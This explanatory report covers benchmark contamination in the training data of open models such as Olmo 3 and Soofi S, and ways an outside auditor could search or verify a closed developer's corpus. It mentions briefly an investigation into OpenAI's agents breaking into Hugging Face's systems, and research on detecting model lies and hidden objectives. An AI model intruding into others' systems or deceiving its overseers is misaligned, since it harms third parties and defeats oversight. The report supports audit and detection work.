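The results for Alibaba's two Qwen models are firmer than the result for Olmo 3. Both Qwen models showed a clear benefit on unseen items after five passes. Olmo 3 showed none at that point, and part of its later gain came from the clean version's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The estimated natural rate may also be too high. If 4 in 10,000 training items duplicate each of 257 MBPP tasks, about a tenth of the corpus duplicates some MBPP task, unless many items match several tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues then applied this rate to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. The model also had ten chances to learn from each duplicate, one in each training pass. The gain of 10 to 11 points shows what this much exposure can do in a small training run, but it should not be subtracted from another model's score.

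### Is similar practice contamination?

People learn to program through exercises such as writing a function that flattens a list. A model that learns to flatten lists the same way has a useful skill. On this view, semantic duplicates are legitimate practice, and a higher score reflects a real improvement.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept much of this objection. They acknowledge that developers may want to train models on every common task, and that these models may work well in practice even if they handle new kinds of problems poorly. But they argue that developers who do this should say so, because readers usually take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles problems it was not trained on.

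The objection is persuasive for MBPP, whose tasks come up constantly in ordinary programming. It is much weaker for MuSR, because few people need a model to solve artificial murder mysteries, and a high score matters mainly as a sign of general reasoning. If the model has learned only how these particular mysteries work, the score is misleading.

Two of the three control benchmarks were poorly suited to showing whether the skill was general. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, so a model could become much better at logic puzzles without improving on it.

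The gain did carry over to HumanEval, which is a better match for MBPP because both test short Python functions. After training on reworded MBPP tasks, the model scored 11.7 points higher on HumanEval. The margin of error is about 10.5 points, so this may have been partly luck, but it counts against the claim that duplicates teach only a narrow skill. One of the Qwen models also improved slightly on TrueDetective. The experiments are good evidence that duplicates can raise a score, but much weaker evidence that the improvement is shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report, alongside each main benchmark, a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

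### Rephrased science questions in a German model

In July 2026, outsiders found test questions in the training data of another open model, Soofi S. A consortium of German research institutes and companies developed this German and English model with funding from the federal economics ministry. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe its training data source by source in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, and explain in a revised version how the contamination happened.

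The consortium had deliberately included QA-base, a dataset meant to contain reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training. Shortly after the model's release, people examining the published dataset noticed that it also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. These included questions from GPQA Diamond, the subset developers most often report, in both English and machine-translated German.

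The mistake happened because the website that hosts GPQA had given the benchmark's only set of questions the default label "train", although GPQA has no training questions. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it collected the whole test. When the consortium checked the rest of QA-base, it found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. It had not reported scores on any of them.

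The model's scores had not revealed the problem. GPQA Diamond accuracy rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the second phase, without a sudden jump. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had at first reported that Soofi S beat Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. The two models have the same design, so the lead seemed to reflect better training data. Some of the lead may have come from the leaked questions, but other differences in the data could also have contributed.

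Other kinds of audit would probably have missed the leak. The consortium created the reworded questions itself, so a proxy search could at best have found the originals. A public summary of the training data would have repeated the consortium's mistaken belief that QA-base contained only training questions. A string search would have missed many of the reworded items. Publishing the dataset let people who knew GPQA read the entries and recognise the questions.

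The consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models in its comparison and published a corrected dataset. It says the rankings did not change. Its software now checks each benchmark against a list of approved training portions, which should prevent the same mistake. The software also searches the final training mix for n-grams from its tests, though this is less useful against reworded questions.

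Nicolas Flores-Herr, a researcher at Fraunhofer IAIS who worked on the project, said the incident shows that openness works, because the community could find the problem only by inspecting the data. AI2 makes a similar argument for its own models, whose published data and code have helped outsiders find problems such as gaps in medical knowledge. The argument is convincing about detection, but the consortium caught the error only after publishing the scores, and a better check before training would have prevented it.

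According to The Decoder, the consortium also pointed to a separate evaluation that used unpublished test questions and confirmed the model's results. This is useful evidence about the model's other abilities, but the check was not independent because Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium.

Even Soofi S is not completely open. Its corpus includes licensed German newspaper and trade-press archives, which made up 1.3% of the data for the first phase. The consortium publishes only statistics about these archives, so outsiders can't search them for test questions.

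### How much does exposure raise a score?

The effect of a leaked question depends partly on when the model sees it. Bordt and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them some test questions as many as 144 times. With roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio Google DeepMind recommended in 2022, even minor contamination inflated the scores. When the researchers used more than five times as much data, the models could forget even the questions they had seen 144 times.

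Many recent models train on far more data than that. Soofi S, for example, trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, so test questions from early in its training might have had little lasting effect. But the reworded GPQA questions came in roughly the last quarter of training, which left less time for their effect to fade. AI2 cited work by Bordt and colleagues, among other research, as a reason to concentrate on midtraining. That work supports cleaning the last stages of training first, though those should include post-training.

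Godey and colleagues used Gaperon, a family of open French and English models they released in 2025, to show the effects of contamination late in training. They had selected the training text for its linguistic quality, and the models wrote fluently but scored poorly on benchmarks. They then deliberately continued training on a mix that included benchmark test sets, which made the scores competitive with those of other models and only moderately harmed the quality of the writing. A reader comparing benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect that the improvement came from training on the tests.

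They also warned that the filters many developers use to select good web pages can accidentally increase contamination. These filters tend to favour educational text, and a page of exam questions looks educational. This may be another reason for the high contamination rates in DCLM-baseline.

Singh and colleagues studied naturally occurring contamination and tested each matching rule by asking whether a model did better on the items the rule flagged. They concluded that contamination may raise scores by much more than developers' recent reports suggested, and that the benefit varies with model size. The longest single match in an item was a better guide to contamination than the total length of all its matches. This makes sense because many short matches may be common phrases, while a long one is probably a copy.

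These measurements come from comparing clean and dirty items, so they could be too high if the dirty items are easier. They may also be too low if exposure to the dirty items helped the model with the clean ones, as happened in the MuSR experiments. Separating these effects requires training a model with and without the test items, which would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

### Can small open models stand in for frontier models?

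The mistakes found in open models could easily happen at a closed developer. A misleading label can fool any automated system, and anyone can forget to search one of several post-training datasets. A larger company may have more staff to check its data, but it also has more data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against assuming that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since they could find the problems only because AI2 had published everything.

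Contamination rates are harder to generalize from open models to closed ones. Closed developers' training data may contain more semantic duplicates than AI2's, because they use larger corpora and may use models to rewrite existing text at scale. But they may also remove more duplicates, for example with a language-model judge like Nvidia's. Outsiders don't know which effect is larger, so the 76% and 100% figures for Olmo 3 are not estimates for GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

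The size of the effect on scores is the least certain finding. Spiesberger and colleagues ran their training experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and added duplicates in a short final round of training, when they probably have the most influence. Larger models tend to memorise more, which could increase the effect. But a model that would solve 95% of a benchmark without having seen it can gain at most 5 points from contamination. Olmo 3 started at 66% on MuSR, so it had much more room to improve.

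## What arrangements would let an outsider search a closed corpus?

People found test questions in the training data for Olmo 3 and Soofi S because they could download it. A developer that won't publish its corpus could still let an auditor search it in confidence. It could run the search for the auditor, provide a search tool, make the files available in a controlled room, or let the auditor work inside the company.

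To compare these arrangements, suppose a closed corpus contains a copy of a fifty-word test question with four words changed, followed by the correct answer. The copy is in a post-training dataset that the developer bought from a contractor.

### The developer runs the auditor's script

The auditor can write a program for the developer to run over the corpus, and the developer returns only counts. A shared protocol that few developers adopted works this way. The auditor might learn that 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 items share a 13-word string with the training data. If the developer also identifies those 60 items, the auditor can compare the model's scores on them with its scores on the other 940.

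This script would miss the altered copy, because four evenly spaced changes leave unbroken runs of only about nine words and no 13-word string survives. The auditor would not be able to tell that anything was missing. The auditor also could not open the documents behind the 60 matches to rule out stock phrases or check whether they include answers.

A rival could learn almost nothing about the developer's sources from counts. The auditor may have more to lose, because running the script on a private benchmark gives its questions to the developer. The auditor could instead send hashes, which are codes computed from the text and very hard to turn back into it. The developer would hash its own data the same way and look for matches. This finds only exact copies, because changing one word changes the hash completely.

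The auditor has to trust that the developer ran the unaltered program on the data from every training stage and returned the true output. A developer that ran it only on pretraining data would have skipped the contractor's dataset.

### The auditor queries an index

The developer could instead index its own corpus, as infini-gram does for public collections, and accept queries over a network. The auditor could then choose the search strings and follow up on the results. Searching for the altered question eight words at a time would return several hits from one document, and an extract from it would show the answer.

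The search would still miss a full paraphrase or a translation unless the developer also indexed the text by meaning. Based on Spiesberger and colleagues' estimate for Olmo 3, indexing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens this way would take about 95,000 GPU-hours, which a frontier developer could afford.

An index can reveal more than match counts. An auditor with unlimited queries could search for sentences from a hundred news archives, or a passage from a novel, and learn which of these sources the developer holds. The extracts returned might also contain someone's home address. The developer could reduce these risks by accepting only strings from benchmarks that the auditor had registered beforehand, and by keeping the extracts short.

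Those limits would also hinder the auditor. After finding the altered question, the auditor would want to search for the contractor's other work, but those searches would not match any registered benchmark. The limits would still leave some legal concerns, because some reading tests quote articles and stories, and a match could reveal that the developer had copied one.

The auditor still has to trust that the index covers the whole corpus and that the server returns every match.

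### The auditor inspects the data in a controlled room

In a controlled room, the auditor works on the developer's machines and cannot take copies away. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that other industries do something similar. Before a merger, each company may put its confidential records into a "clean room" that only a "clean team" can enter. Members of the team stay out of business decisions in which knowing what the records contain would create a conflict of interest.

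This arrangement lets the auditor do nearly everything researchers did with Olmo 3. The auditor can read whole documents, count duplicates and search by meaning. In the example, the auditor could open the contractor's dataset and see how many other test questions it contained. But the files alone might not show whether the developer trained on the dataset once or five times, or dropped it before training.

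An auditor who cannot carry files out will still remember what was in them. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. They also mention the concern that an auditor who works for several developers could pass information from one to another.

Secure enclaves may eventually keep each side's secrets from the other. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. According to Brundage and colleagues, the organisation OpenMined has tested enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Searching tens of terabytes of training data against a private benchmark would be a much larger job.

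### The inspection of OpenAI's data

A copyright lawsuit provides a detailed example of a controlled room. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles. When the Times first requested evidence, OpenAI offered to let the newspaper inspect the pretraining data for the models behind ChatGPT, under rules the two sides would negotiate.

The plaintiffs, filing jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), described what followed in a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI. Negotiations took five months. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently and that a search would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox" of laptops in a single room in San Francisco, and the court ordered the parties to set it up. The law firms for the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city, so lawyers and experts flew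 across the country to use it.

The plaintiffs counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and shut down running searches. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of their two virtual machines (simulated computers). The erased material had taken more than 150 hours of work, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could no longer use it to show where the articles had been in the training data.

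OpenAI disputed this account. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (2024), the two sides argued over whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it. The plaintiffs, who had begun with the right to inspect the files themselves, then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run instead.

In the July 2026 motion, the plaintiffs also alleged that OpenAI had been able to search its training data all along, and had already searched it for their articles as part of an internal project called Giraffe. They say they learned this in April 2026, when an OpenAI engineer testified for a second time. Most of his testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for. It responded to the motion by accusing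 them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*.

The court does not appear to have ruled on these allegations. But according to a press report quoted by Currier, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already found the engineer badly underprepared for his first session and ordered him back for three and a half more hours.

OpenAI wrote in its March 2023 GPT-4 report that it had searched its pretraining data for strings from exam questions. A year and a half later, it told the court that it lacked efficient search tools. Both statements could be true, because scanning for a few thousand short strings is much easier than looking for millions of articles. A contamination auditor needs only to scan for short strings.

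The two sides could easily avoid many of the practical failures by agreeing on the software before the auditor arrives and backing up the results where the developer's engineers cannot erase them. They would also need to widen the scope of the search, because OpenAI offered only pretraining data, and an auditor limited to that would never have seen the contractor's dataset.

### Why a court order is different

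In the same litigation, the plaintiffs sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. OpenAI argued that handing over whole conversations would invade its users' privacy, and offered to run a search and produce only the relevant ones. A district judge upheld the order to hand over all 20 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). The ruling does not concern training data, but it shows that a court can give an opponent more access than a developer is willing to offer.

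A court can also question employees under oath and punish a company for withholding evidence. A contamination auditor has none of these powers and rarely has grounds for a lawsuit.

Litigation would be a poor template for routine audits, though. The plaintiffs counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before the one in July 2026, and by then most of the models at issue were years old. The plaintiffs were also searching for their own articles and had no reason to look for test questions. The public learns little from such a search, too. The engineer's testimony was largely redacted in public court documents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

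Voluntary access could be faster and wider, since a willing developer can explain its file formats and fix a broken machine the same day. But the developer can also end the search when the auditor starts to find something embarrassing.

### The auditor works inside the company

An auditor inside the company, often called an embedded evaluator, can search the data, see records and talk to staff. The auditor might learn things that the files alone don't show, such as that a contractor had reworded a public benchmark, that the model saw the reworded version three times near the end of training, and that nobody had run the decontamination filter on it. Interviews could also show whether the developer knew about this.

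Of these arrangements, embedding an auditor exposes the most, because the auditor may learn about training methods and unreleased models that have nothing to do with benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators could take such knowledge to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Employees may be less willing to tell an auditor about a mistake while a colleague is watching.

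The auditor still has to trust that staff are candid and that the records are complete. In August 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many public models and datasets. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they might have based their conclusions on incomplete records.

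### Training data in two auditing proposals

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading developers. Higher levels give the auditor more access and more confidence in the result. The table shows what each level offers on training data, with the costs and dates that the proposal estimated in January 2026:

| Level | Duration | Access to training data | Rough cost | Feasible |
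|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Company statements about training | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months | Subsets of the data | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| 3 | Several years | The training data | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | The data, with means to detect deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

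Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level would allow a full contamination audit, and at level 1 the auditor mostly relies on what the company reports.

At level 2, much depends on how the subset is chosen. If the auditor receives a random tenth of the documents, a test question that appears in one document has a 10% chance of being in the sample, and a question that appears in five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being there at least once. A random sample can therefore help estimate how much contamination there is, but it can't show that a particular question is absent from the corpus. A sample picked by the developer may not support even an estimate.

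A developer that will open only part of its corpus would do better to open all of the midtraining and post-training data, where the auditor in the example would find the altered question.

The levels fit contamination audits poorly because Brundage and colleagues designed them for examining a whole company for risks such as misuse of its models, theft and harmful model behaviour. Searching for test questions requires the complete corpus but not years of access to internal messages, so it could cost far less than a level 3 audit and start sooner. Brundage and colleagues do discuss contamination as a threat to the audit's own tests. They want developers to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission, and suggest that auditors add canary strings, which could later reveal a breach.

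Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when auditors can make up for limited access to a model by testing it more heavily. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the model's internals the probe could access, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. The "data" in the title means the number of queries, not the training data.

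In the first of three tasks, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unfairness is visible in the model's answers.

In the second task, the probe had to detect when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe given only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to all the internal layers raised the average AUC to about 0.69.

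The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internal layers, the AUC was 0.90. With access to one layer, it was 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. These probes worked much less well on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, and even those with the most access and data averaged 0.67.

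Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, though they say their method could cover it. The closest evidence they cite is an earlier experiment in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team also had the weights, the result doesn't show how much the training data helped.

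Extra queries are probably a poor substitute for the corpus in a contamination audit. Under Shihab and colleagues' formula, a behavioural test with an e of 0.3 would need about 27,500 items to detect that a model had seen 5% of them. Most benchmarks are far smaller, and an auditor can't add to the questions that the developer may have copied. An auditor with the corpus can look up each question, even if the benchmark has only 30.

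### Do current promises cover training data?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. But Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could examine and how they would report. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors. At that point, neither promise guaranteed that an outsider could search the training data.

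The White House accord of 29 September is even less specific. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page document is voluntary and does not specify how the reviews should work, so a company could keep the pledge without opening any of its corpus.

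Legislation could require audits of frontier developers. Goyal and colleagues cite one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill's supporters want a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

To reliably help contamination auditors, a law would have to give them a right to search training data, and preferably name every training stage. A developer could satisfy a general duty to undergo an audit with tests of the finished model. The usefulness of the FRONTIER Act and state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 to these auditors therefore depends on whether they include such wording.

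In the OpenAI litigation, outsiders searched part of a closed frontier corpus, but they were looking for news articles and did not publish an audit. In the 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues, every overlap figure for a closed corpus came from the developer, although Writer used an outside script to produce its figure. Someone may have published a third-party contamination audit since then, but the terms of access are still unsettled two years later, so such audits are at least not routine.

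### Who decides what the auditor publishes?

Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

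Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. Faculty may be one of the new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over whole reports. Evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

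How much redaction matters for a contamination audit depends on what counts as confidential. There is little reason to redact overlap percentages, but the name of the contractor who supplied an altered question could well be a trade secret. But other developers may have bought the same dataset and would need the name to check their own models.

A developer with the right to approve an auditor's reports could mislead readers even if every published figure were correct. Suppose an auditor searches for ten benchmarks and finds three heavily contaminated. If the developer approves only the other seven results, readers will think the corpus is clean. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their methods before they start. If the auditor also published the list of ten benchmarks in advance, anyone could see that three results were missing.

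More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators' work, including control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Developers can fairly reply that an evaluator could publish something sensitive by accident, and that the company needs a chance to prevent it. A short review period would be enough if the company could object only to specific confidential details and the evaluator could disclose each objection.

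### Developers' objections

Cost is the weakest objection, since indexing even a very large corpus costs little compared with training a model on it. Staff time is a more realistic expense, because someone has to gather datasets from several teams, explain them to the auditor and remove passwords and personal details from anything the auditor will read.

Developers have a stronger case on secrecy, because an auditor who browses the corpus will learn how they built it. They could limit this by combining the arrangements. The auditor could start with counts from a script, then use an index to examine the matches, and enter a controlled room only if the matches pointed to a particular dataset. In the example, however, a script that looked only for long exact strings would have found nothing to follow up, so the first search would need to use short strings and also compare meanings.

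Legal exposure is probably the most serious obstacle, because it gives developers a reason not to build a fast search index for auditors. In the copyright case, OpenAI told the court that searching its data was slow and difficult. A developer with such an index could hardly make that argument, and copyright owners would ask to use the index.

Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith audits. Such a rule might stop copyright owners from using an auditor's index or notes as evidence. But it could also help a developer hide unlawful copying, so copyright owners would have good reason to oppose it. A narrower rule could protect the audit's results while leaving courts free to order their own searches of the same data. Developers would gain less from this narrower rule, because the index would still exist.

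### Auditors who depend on permission

An auditor has reasons to avoid displeasing a developer that selects it, pays it and gives it access to the corpus. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that many AI assessors are small organisations, so losing one client could be serious. Some assessors may also own shares in a former employer or hope to work there later.

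Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, that their payment not depend on the findings, and that audit firms not rely too heavily on one client. In other fields, the usual limit for one client is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, though this may be impractical in an industry with so few leading developers. Even under these rules, auditors may hope that the company will hire them again, so Brundage and colleagues also call for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit. One way would be to charge all large developers a fee and put the money into a fund that assigns the auditors.

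Outside evaluators can face pressure from their need for future access as well as from money. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that they had made some decisions with the risk in mind that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outside evaluators after future incidents. Independent funding would not solve this, because evaluators would still need developers to invite them.

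Employees may face pressure too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, colleagues who believe the two may be less willing to tell an auditor about a forgotten dataset.

A contamination audit is less open to this kind of pressure than an assessment of a company's safety culture, because the result is largely a matter of counting if the auditor fixes the benchmarks, matching rule and thresholds in advance. The developer can still influence the result by withholding part of the corpus. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. A contamination auditor who was denied the post-training data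 could report this alongside the counts and decline to call any benchmark clean.

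## How can an auditor know it searched the right data?

A developer that grants full access could still hand over the wrong files. It could delete every benchmark question before the auditor arrives, or leave out a contractor's dataset that contained them. The auditor's search would then find nothing, even though the model had trained on the questions. This could also happen by accident, since a company may lose track of which version of a dataset a model used. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that in machine learning audits generally, even an auditor whom everyone trusts can get a distorted result if the parties alter their inputs, deliberately or not, before the audit.

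The auditor therefore needs to know that the developer has not changed the data since some earlier date, and that it trained the model on that data and nothing else. Cryptography solves the first problem well, but the second is much harder.

### Fixing the corpus in advance

A cryptographic commitment ties someone to a piece of data without revealing it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a locked box: the recipient cannot see inside, and the sender cannot change the contents after handing it over. A developer can make a commitment by publishing a hash of the data. The hash may be only 32 bytes long, however large the file is, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

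A single hash of the whole corpus would not help a remote auditor much, because checking it requires the whole corpus. With a hash tree, the developer can prove facts about individual strings. Suppose a corpus contains only four strings. The developer sorts them alphabetically and hashes each one:

| Position | String | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a baker sells | H1 |
| 2 | a farmer owns | H2 |
| 3 | a red balloon | H3 |
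| 4 | a train leaves | H4 |

The developer then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. Hashing H12 and H34 together gives the root, the only code the developer publishes.

To prove that "a farmer owns" is in the corpus, the developer sends the auditor H1 and H34. The auditor hashes the string to get H2, combines H1 and H2 to get H12, and combines H12 with H34. If the result equals the published root, the string was in the tree when the developer published the root.

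To prove that "a gardener plants" is absent, the developer shows the two strings that would be its neighbours, "a farmer owns" and "a red balloon", and proves in the same way that they are in positions 2 and 3. There is no position between 2 and 3, so if the list is sorted correctly, it does not contain "a gardener plants".

These proofs stay short even for a very large corpus, because each level of the tree adds only one hash. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has at most about 15 trillion 13-token strings. A tree that size has 44 levels, so the proof for one string contains 44 hashes, or about 1.4 kilobytes.

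The absence proof is unreliable if the list is not properly sorted. A developer could put "a gardener plants" after "a train leaves", and the proof of its absence would still look valid. The developer could also leave a document's strings out of the tree. A remote auditor could check random entries, as Rajore and colleagues suggest for checking the quality of secret test questions. If 95% of the entries were sound, 100 random checks would all pass only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰), so 100 passes are good evidence that at least 95% are sound. But they would not rule out a thousand missing benchmark questions among trillions of strings. An auditor in a controlled room could do better by rebuilding the tree from the files and comparing the roots.

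Neighbours can also reveal private text, since the string next to a test question may come from someone's email. The developer can avoid this by sorting the hashes instead of the strings, so the auditor sees only hashes.

How much a commitment proves depends on when the developer publishes the root. A root published the day before an audit shows only that the data hasn't changed since then. A root published before the auditor names the benchmarks stops the developer from deleting those questions in response, and one published before training also stops the developer from cleaning the data afterwards. A root would improve the protocol that Zhang and colleagues designed, in which the developer runs an outsider's script and returns the scores, because the developer could not later change which data it claims to have searched.

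But a root cannot show what the model trained on. A developer could commit to its entire corpus except the contractor's dataset, train on that dataset anyway, and still give a valid proof that each test question is absent from the tree.

### Checking the training records

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give the auditor a transcript of the training run. The transcript contains the data in the order the model saw it, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers it learns) saved during training. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs.

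Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, but an auditor can repeat a small part. cleverhans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a blog post on an earlier scheme, explains how. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The two never match exactly because hardware introduces small random differences, so the scheme allows a gap of about a hundredth of the usual distance between two independently trained models.

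Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that an auditor can apply to every part of the run. For a while, a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has not seen. They measure this with the model's loss, which is lower when it predicts a text better:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0, and the loss on one document falls from 3.0 to 2.8 between two checkpoints. Its memorisation (the average loss minus its own) rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on it between those checkpoints. One document is weak evidence, but the pattern was clear when the researchers sampled 1% of the data.

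A dishonest developer might look for a false dataset that would produce the same final model. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive the initial weights and the order of the data from hashes of all the documents. Changing one document changes the whole order, so the real checkpoints no longer match it.

They tested these checks on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. The new tests used 1.3% as much computation as training, not counting any training segments the auditor repeats. In the GPT-2 experiments, the tests detected a transcript that joined two separate runs and one that filled a gap with invented checkpoints.

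Hidden extra data matters most for contamination and is harder to catch. The memorisation test cannot detect it, because the auditor does not know which text to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment of the run, the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong. But that addition was roughly 25 million tokens, in a segment of about 490 million. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, about 250 times fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions. An auditor could use it to expose a developer that hid a large dataset, but probably not one that hid a single benchmark file.

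The method also requires an auditor whom the developer trusts with its data, code and weights, and who has the hardware to repeat parts of the training run. It does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates some of that data during training and the developer cannot commit to it in advance. This gap is serious because the copied ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3 were in its reinforcement-learning data. A developer could still commit in advance to the list of problems it planned to use, since only the model's attempts at them are generated during training.

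### Proving the training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, use such proofs in a system called ZKAudit:

1. The developer commits to every training item and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
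2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which the model sees the items.
3. The developer proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. An auditor sends a function to run on the data. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the function on the committed data.

In a contamination audit, the function could count the benchmark items that share a 13-word string with the training data. In principle, the auditor would get a count that must have come from the model's actual training data, without seeing any documents or having to trust the developer.

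A developer can use cryptographic proofs to show which data it trained a model on, but in practice this works only for very small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the method on a film recommender and MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, though anyone could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Checking a set of 1,020 flower photographs for copyrighted images cost $108. The guarantees depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the developer has to reveal the model's architecture but not its weights.

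The image experiments also covered only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. ZKAudit lets a developer start from a public pretrained model, and the proof then doesn't cover the data used to train that model. For a language model, this would leave pretraining unchecked unless the developer started from random weights.

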